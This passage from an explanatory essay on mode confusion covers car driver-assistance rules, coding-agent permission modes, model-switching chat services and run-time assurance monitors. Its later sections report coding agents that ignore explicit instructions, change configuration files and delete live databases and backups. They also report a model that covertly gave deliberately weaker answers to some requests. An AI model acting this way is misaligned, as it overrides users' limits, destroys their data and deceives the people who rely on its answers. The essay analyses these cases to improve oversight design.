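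Mode confusion can also cause the other two problems. A driver who wrongly believes the car needs no supervision has a reason to look away, and after a few uneventful trips may trust a level 2 system as if it were level 3. Investigators who know only where the driver was looking cannot tell which problem came first.

### What UN Regulation 171 asks for

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers level 2 systems and came into force in September 2024. Countries that apply it use it to decide whether a manufacturer may sell a type of car. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. The details below come from the original version of the regulation.

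The regulation requires manufacturers to design the controls and displays so that they do not cause "mode confusion" with other systems in the car. Its list of definitions does not include the term, so the approval authority must judge what counts. Bredereke and Lankenau complained about the same vagueness in the research literature.

The system must also be off each time the driver starts the car, whatever mode it was in before, and only a deliberate action may turn it on. When the driver switches it off, it must not hand over to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This rule prevents one form of the confusion between levels 1 and 2, in which a driver cancels the assistance and cruise control stays on without the driver noticing. It does not cover the example of the missing lane markings, because in that case the car switched off the steering assistance by itself.

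The display must show whether the system or feature is active or in stand-by, and the driver must be able to distinguish this status from that of any fully automated driving system in the same car. If the system detects that it has reached its limits, it must notify the driver immediately. Manufacturers must also prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active, the "ping-ponging" that Leveson and Palmer feared in their repaired autopilot.

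The car must also watch the driver. Above 10 kilometres an hour, the longest delays that the regulation allows are:

| Response | Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Instruction to take control | Not specified | 13 seconds |
| The car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

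A driver who mistakenly believes the car is in a hands-free mode will therefore see a warning within 10 seconds and hear or feel one within 20. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers more than half a kilometre in 20 seconds, but the driver is still watching the road.

These warnings do not help a driver who has both hands on the wheel and watches the road but is wrong about the mode, and who may be waiting for the car to take the next bend. According to the regulation, monitoring systems can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly detect whether the driver is mentally engaged. The eye warnings also conflict slightly with the mode display, because they do not count the instrument panel as part of the road scene. A driver who studies the display for five seconds therefore gets a request to look up.

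### Checking the regulation by hand

The regulation defines system modes precisely enough for an analyst to treat them as a state machine. A system is either off or on, and when on it is either active or in stand-by. Stand-by is passive if nothing prevents the system from becoming active, and inactive if something does. Each feature can be in its own mode, so a car with one feature for speed and one for steering has up to 16 combinations of these four modes.

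Two of the tests that Byrnes and Sturton ran on the cruise control standard are easy to apply here by hand. The first, determinism, requires that the same circumstances always lead to the same next mode.

| What happens while the system is active | Next mode |
|---|---|
| It detects that it has passed one of its limits | Stand-by |
| A failure affects the whole system | Off |
| Some other condition for staying active no longer holds | Stand-by or off, as the manufacturer chooses |

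The last row fails the test, and the choice between off and stand-by can matter in practice. A system that is off stays off until the driver turns it on, but the text does not require the driver to do anything before a system in stand-by becomes active again. So in one car the steering assistance might return by itself when conditions improve, while in another the driver would have to switch it back on. Someone who learned on the first car could wait for the assistance to return in the second without realising they have to switch it on.

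The other test requires that the mode never change unless the driver does something. These systems fail it by design, because a car should not keep steering when it can no longer detect the lane. As with the autopilot that levels off by itself, the useful question is whether the driver can anticipate the change and notice it.

Degani and Heymann's approach suggests a gap in the display requirements. The regulation requires the car to show stand-by but does not specifically require it to distinguish passive from inactive. If a passive system can start steering at any moment and an inactive one cannot, a driver who sees only "stand-by" cannot predict whether the system might start steering. The remedy would be to split the indication, as designers had to do for the low gear in Degani and Heymann's gearbox example. A manufacturer might do this anyway, because the regulation calls in general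 terms for messages that help the driver understand the system's state.

The rules for overriding the system are a good example of what Leveson called inconsistent behaviour.

| What the driver does | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control resumes by itself |
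| Steers | The steering assistance gives way, but the rule on overriding does not specify whether it resumes by itself |

The first two rows differ for good reason. A driver who brakes has usually seen a danger, and a car that sped up again afterwards could drive into it. But the second row describes the behaviour that surprised Degani when his forgotten cruise control took over at the exit. A car that meets the regulation would do the same, but its display must show that the system is active, so the driver no longer has to depend on memory alone.

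Changes in the speed limit can cause a similar surprise. If a driver sets a maximum of 80 kilometres an hour on a road with a limit of 100, and the limit drops to 60, the car must automatically lower its maximum to 60. The rules do not appear to settle whether the car should go back to 80 or up to 100 when the limit returns to 100. The manufacturer decides such cases, and must document what the car does and demonstrate it to the authority. The car must give a sound or vibration when the limit changes, but the driver may turn that signal off permanently. The change in the car's maximum speed is strictly a change of target within one mode, like the 3,000-foot target altitude that the Asiana pilot forgot, so an analyst who modelled only the modes would miss it.

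These hand checks show where two cars that both meet the regulation may behave differently, which matters to anyone who rents a car or buys a new one. They don't show that a particular car confuses its drivers, because a manufacturer can make sensible choices wherever the regulation leaves them open and display the result well.

### What manufacturers have to disclose

To check a real car for mode confusion, an analyst needs to know how it changes mode. The regulation requires manufacturers to publish free information on the system's modes and the transitions between them, its limits, how to override it and what its signals mean. People without technical knowledge must be able to understand this information, so it will resemble a pilot's guide more than a specification. Manufacturers give the detailed material to the approval authority, including a full list of the system's messages and how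 it interacts with other systems in the car.

An outside researcher could turn the published information into a state machine, as Byrnes and Sturton did with the cruise control standard. This would describe what the manufacturer tells drivers, which may differ from what the car does. The approval authority has descriptions of both and could compare them, as Rushby proposed for instruction manuals. In the Asiana case, such a comparison would have shown that the manuals left out the reset of the autothrottle. The regulation requires an audit of the manufacturer's documents, track and road tests, and monitoring of cars in service, but the requirements on modes and displays do not include a systematic search of this kind.

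Even a complete and correct description helps only the drivers who read it. According to the regulation, neither its provisions nor the authority can guarantee that drivers will review and understand the material. An analyst who used the published information as the driver's mental model would be assuming an unusually diligent driver.

The rules are also changing quickly. The United Nations (2025) notified countries of amendments to the regulation, and an April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would clarify the original version. A larger revision covers hands-free driving and manoeuvres that the car starts itself, both of which the original left for later. The UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft and sent it for a vote in June 2026. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the improvements to driver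 monitoring but worried that the extensions would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

Norway's concern is partly about mode confusion. As long as every assistance mode requires hands on the wheel, drivers can feel the difference between assistance and automated driving, much as the users in Sellen's experiment could feel the pedal they were holding down. If assistance also allows hands off, drivers can take their hands off the wheel in both modes and have to rely on the display to know whether they may look away.

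## Learned controllers, AI assistants and agents

Engineers wrote the rules that autopilots and driver-assistance systems follow when they change mode, so an analyst can search those rules. A learned model gets its behaviour from training, and nobody writes down how it will act in each situation. But most products also include ordinary software that controls what the model may do, which model answers, or when a simpler controller takes over. This software has modes in the usual sense, so the methods work on it much as before. They are harder to apply when behaviour changes inside the model itself.

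### Permission modes in a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI model that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, has six permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking. The table summarises five of them, based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The sixth, for unattended jobs, blocks any action the user has not approved in advance.

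| Mode | What the agent can normally do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Also edit files, and move or delete them inside the project's folder |
| Plan | Explore the project and propose changes, but not edit until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Everything, unless a second AI model that reviews its actions blocks one |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no review |

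The request "fix this bug" can therefore lead to a question, a finished edit or a written plan, depending on the mode. Ordinary code enforces these modes. As Anthropic explains, instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. Users also cannot change the permission mode by asking the agent in chat.

In a terminal, the status bar shows the active mode, but the documentation describes several of the six features on Leveson's list.

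Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and released it generally in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode pauses if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes, so approving that one action also stops the prompts for later ones. A user who expected the agent to keep asking every time would be wrong, much like the captain who turned the vertical speed wheel meaning to change only the rate of climb.

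Claude Code's plan mode behaves inconsistently. It normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but not if the user started the session with bypass permissions available, even if they never switched to bypass mode. The model still has instructions not to edit, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt. Anthropic lists only one status-bar label for plan mode, so two sessions can both show "plan mode on" when only one of them blocks edits.

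There is also a hidden mode, bypass permissions. A user can follow a session running on their own computer from a phone or the Claude website, where a menu shows the session's mode. The menu never shows bypass permissions, so if someone switches to that mode at the computer, the menu still shows the previous one.

An earlier version had a trap like the Insert key. Shift+Tab normally moves to the next permission mode. When the user was adding a comment to a prompt about a file, the same keys approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. A user typing the reason for a refusal could therefore grant permission by mistake. Anthropic changed this, and pressing Shift+Tab while adding a comment now only closes the comment field.

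Claude Code handles one problem that caught the captain in kill-the-capture. A user may change the mode while the reviewing model is still checking an action. If Claude Code would not have requested that review in the new mode, it discards the verdict and usually asks the user instead.

The starting mode is harder to predict. On most individual and team plans, a session normally starts in auto mode, but the first session after installation usually starts in Manual. Someone who tries the program once and comes back the next day may find it in a different mode, although a notice appears the first time this happens. The rules are deterministic, but they would fail Byrnes and Sturton's test of consistent behaviour because the outcome depends on things the user may not know.

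According to slides from UT Austin, OpenAI's Codex has two permission settings, one for what the agent can access and another for when it must ask for approval. An analyst would have to treat each combination as a mode, because a user who knows only that the agent will not ask cannot tell what it can access.

### A permission that outlasts the session

Claude Code's prompts often include an option to approve an action and turn off further prompts about it. According to Anthropic, approval to edit files lasts until the session ends, while approval to run a command is permanent for that command in that project.

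This difference can illustrate Rushby's method on a small scale. The example uses the rules in Claude Code's documentation and a hypothetical mental model, that of a user in Manual mode who has learned from file edits that approvals end with the session.

| Event | Effect in Claude Code | Effect in the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves file edits without further prompts | Edits allowed | Edits allowed |
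| The user approves the test command without further prompts | Command allowed | Command allowed |
| The user ends the session and starts another | Edits no longer allowed, command still allowed | Neither allowed |

The invariant is that Claude Code and the mental model agree about what the agent may do without asking. Trying the events in every order leads to six states, two of which break the invariant. The shortest error trace has two events:

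| Event | Can the command run without asking? | What the user expects | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | Holds |
| The user approves the test command without further prompts | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| The user starts a new session | Yes | No | Broken |

Suppose the command is "npm test", which runs whatever test script the project contains. A colleague later changes the script so that it also clears a shared database. In the next session, the agent runs the tests without asking, although the user expects a chance to refuse.

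If command approvals also ended with the session, the search would reach four states and find no errors, but users would have to approve the same harmless tests every day. The designers could instead correct the user's mental model. In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows which command the agent may run in future but not how long the approval lasts. The designers could add "in this project, until you remove it". Users can also open a list of saved rules, but someone who believes the approval has lapsed has no reason to check it.

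In auto mode, a user can make the opposite mistake and assume that a prohibition is permanent when it may lapse. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not send its changes to the project's shared copy, the reviewing model blocks such actions. But Claude Code does not save the prohibition as a rule. The reviewing model rereads the conversation at each check, so the prohibition may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces.

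Nobody has shown that many users hold these beliefs. But *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found signs of confusion in logs of programmers' conversations with an assistant that had no tools. Some users seemed unsure whether the assistant remembered earlier sessions or would respond to system-style commands such as "clear".

### Chat services that switch models

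A chat service can change which model answers without the user choosing to switch. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent harder questions to a version that reasoned for longer, as Fortune (2025) reported. The router then broke for part of a day. In an update that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" and promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

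The next month, OpenAI began testing a switch to another model for sensitive and emotional subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement also reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that users got no notice otherwise, so naming the model on request helps only users who already suspect a change.

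OpenAI later moved automatic switching to longer reasoning into a settings menu. According to a 2026 version of its help page, the Instant setting on two paid plans no longer switches to longer reasoning by itself, and typing "think harder" does not change the setting. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT can still switch for safety. Usage limits cause another indirect mode change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that a user on the $200 plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to an earlier model at medium effort.

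Anthropic has documented a similar switch in more detail. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that check every request for subjects such as building malware. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a less capable model from the company's Opus series may answer a flagged request. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the reply is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it.

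Anthropic tells users about this mode change, but they may still misunderstand how long it lasts. After one flagged request, the conversation stays on Opus, even for later, harmless requests. The model menu shows which model is in use, but a user who thought the notice applied to a single answer might not check it. The cause of the switch may also be hard to identify, because the safeguards examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. If the user switches back to Fable while the flagged request is still in the conversation, the safeguards may switch to Opus again, which is another case of "ping-ponging".

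Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they decide what to do. Other companies' programs that use Fable through Anthropic's API do not switch automatically by default. When a request is flagged, they receive an ordinary success code and a reason for stopping, so a program that checks only the code could mistake a refusal for an answer.

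One safeguard in Claude Fable 5 was originally invisible to users. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. According to the safety document quoted by Willison (2026), possible methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

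This mode was hidden by design. Users had no way to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Researchers and developers protested, and Anthropic apologised the day after the release. It promised that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus "every time", according to Fortune (2026).

Designers of cockpit displays want the pilot to succeed, so they rarely have a reason to hide a mode. A safeguard against misuse may be harder to evade if people cannot tell when it is active, but hiding this from people who would misuse the system also hides it from legitimate users.

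### A learned controller with a conventional backup

Engineers often cannot prove that a learned controller will always act safely. One solution, called run-time assurance, adds a simple conventional controller as a backup and a monitor that switches control between the two.

As an illustration, suppose a neural network flies a delivery drone that must stay inside a boundary. The backup can only brake and hover. Ten times a second, the monitor checks the drone's position and speed and calculates whether the backup could still stop it in time. If the drone flies towards the boundary at v = 10 metres a second and can slow down by a = 5 metres a second every second, its stopping distance is:

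v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

Before the next check, the drone may travel another metre and speed up slightly. At this speed, the monitor could switch to the backup when the drone is 15 metres from the boundary, which leaves room for both. This method doesn't depend on how the network works. If the measurements are right and the brakes work as expected, the drone stays inside the boundary whatever the network commands. A strong tailwind could break that guarantee by making the drone take longer to stop.

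The switch is an indirect mode change because the drone's position and speed trigger it. It also changes what the operator's commands do. The network flies to the destination the operator sets, but the backup ignores the destination while braking. Suppose a new destination returns control to the network once the drone has stopped.

| State | The drone gets too close to the boundary | The drone stops | The operator sets a destination |
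|---|---|---|---|
| Network flying | goes to "backup braking" | no change of state | the network flies there |
| Backup braking | no change of state | goes to "backup hovering" | ignored |
| Backup hovering | no change of state | no change of state | goes to "network flying" |

By Degani and Heymann's reasoning, the display must distinguish braking from hovering rather than show only "backup active", because setting a destination has no effect in the second row but starts the network in the third. The operator also needs to know why the backup took over. Otherwise, they may set the same destination again and send the drone back towards the boundary. Showing how close the drone is to the switching point would help the operator anticipate the change.

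The table has only three states, although the network may contain millions of numbers. An analyst can search the table because it allows any behaviour from the network. Rushby simplified the autopilot in the same way, and his comparison with a mental model applies here unchanged. The analyst cannot tell from the search how often the network will trigger the backup. If that happens very rarely, Javaux's theory suggests that operators will forget the rule for returning control.

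Rushby's later work with Robin Bloomfield concerns assurance, which means justifying confidence in a system with evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) includes machine learning among the new challenges for assurance. It proposes more rigorous assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to a claim about a system. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps of the argument to be deductive, so that a conclusion must be true if the statements supporting it are true.

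By this standard, the argument for the drone has a gap, because the display can show that the backup is active without the operator knowing it. The argument also needs evidence that operators notice and understand the display, and eye-tracking studies of pilots give reason to doubt that they always will. In their later *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby favour trusting learned components as little as possible and guarding them with simpler systems that engineers can understand.

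Claude Code's auto mode has a similar structure but weaker protection. Its monitor is itself a learned model, and Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. If the monitor repeatedly blocks actions, Claude Code falls back on prompting the user, who may have stopped paying attention by then.

### Behaviour that changes without a declared mode

A learned model can also start to act differently when no mode has changed in the software around it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a case in which a coding agent was explicitly told not to modify any existing code but changed core configuration files, and the system would no longer start. Nobody defined a mode for this behaviour and no variable in the software records one, though someone might say the agent had entered a careless mode.

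Leveson's search cannot begin, because no specification lists the conditions for the change. Rushby's method needs a state machine for the automation, and a language model's state would have to include the whole conversation so far. Rushby's final autopilot model had seven states, whereas a language model that works with 100,000 word fragments could receive 10⁵⁰ different messages of ten fragments each. Rushby left out exact altitudes, but nobody knows which details of a conversation an analyst could safely leave out, because a small change of wording or a file the agent read an hour ago may affect what it does.

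Updates are a further problem because they can change how a mode behaves without changing its name, even if the mode is declared. In auto mode, Claude Code used to block all direct pushes to a project's default branch, the main version of its code. Version 2.1.203 allowed routine ones, and version 2.1.211 allowed pushes to nearly any branch, subject to checks on their content. A user who had learned the old rule would then have an outdated mental model of the mode. Anthropic documents these changes, so an analyst could update the state machine and repeat the search. Retraining a model also changes its behaviour, but does not produce a list of altered rules.

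Users, too, lack a good starting point for a mental model. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that people carry over expectations from predictable machines or human colleagues, and that neither set of expectations fits generative AI. These systems do some tasks better than people and fail at others for reasons that are hard to see.

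Bredereke and Lankenau's definition does not help much here, because it covers what can happen but not how often. Suppose a user thinks an agent will ignore an instruction once in 1,000 times, and it actually does so once in 20. The user badly underestimates the risk, but the mental model and the agent allow the same events, so a refinement check finds no confusion. Yet a user who believes the agent always obeys counts as confused, even if the agent disobeys only once in a million times. A user whose mental model allows any behaviour also passes the check, although that model is useless for predicting what the agent will do.

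An algorithm can extract a state machine from a learned system's behaviour by trying many sequences of inputs and grouping together the situations that lead to the same responses. Combéfis and colleagues used a learning algorithm in a similar way to generate mental models. This method is most promising for a small controller with few inputs and outputs. But the extracted machine may lack a rare behaviour that the algorithm never triggered, so a search that finds no problem is weaker evidence than it was with Rushby's deliberately permissive rules. A language model that responds differently to the same request is even harder to reduce to a few states.

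STPA can start without a state machine. An analyst could list "the agent deletes the database" as an unsafe control action and write a scenario in which the agent disregards an instruction. The analyst can then write a useful requirement, such as that the agent's account must not be able to delete the database, without knowing why the model would disregard the instruction. But the analyst still has to think of the dangerous command, and a general-purpose agent can issue far more kinds of command than the tiltrotor pilot in Basnight's analysis.

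### Mode confusion or misplaced trust?

Many of the failures researchers have collected do not depend on a false belief about a mode. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) groups failures during interaction by whether users know what role an agent is playing, can see what it is doing, and can stop or redirect it. In one of its examples, a coding agent made by Cursor deleted a company's live database and the backups in about nine seconds, so even a user who knew which mode was active would have had little chance to intervene. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) also covers agents that ask for help too rarely or too often, which is a fault in the agent's judgement rather than in the user's understanding of its settings.

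Another example is less clear. An agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. If the founder knew the freeze was only an instruction to the model, the model failed to follow it. If the founder thought the software would enforce the freeze, the founder also had a false belief about the mode. A model that follows instructions more reliably or an account with restricted permissions would address the first problem, while the false belief would call for a display that distinguishes what the software enforces from what the user has only requested.

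Research on permission prompts suggests that inattention and over-trust are common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a simulated agent that took actions beyond the user's request, and compared approving each action, leaving the review to a model and writing standing rules in advance. The experiment had 113 participants, according to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Standing rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either alternative, partly because participants set most of their rules to "ask". A person then explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that occurred. Someone answering a prompt can see that the agent is asking, so these participants probably misjudged the action rather than the mode.

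Salerno and colleagues found similar results in their own study, in which they interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

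The survey also gives some reason to suspect that users' mental models are faulty. Of the respondents, 73.0 per cent said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6 per cent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, so more than a third must have reported both. Several interviewees understood the agent's visible output but not what happened behind it, and one could not tell what an agent's helpers were doing when several worked at once. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study, also found a mismatch between users' mental models and what agents could do. Such a mismatch is broader than mode confusion because it includes mistakes about the agent's general abilities.

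These figures measure how confident people are and how they respond to prompts, but not whether they know what their agent is set to do. Researchers could test this more directly by interrupting people at work, asking what the agent could do next without permission, and comparing their answers with its settings. Those who answered wrongly would have mode confusion, which a clearer display might reduce. If people answered correctly but still approved a harmful action, they would need fewer and more informative prompts, or an agent that could not carry out that action.
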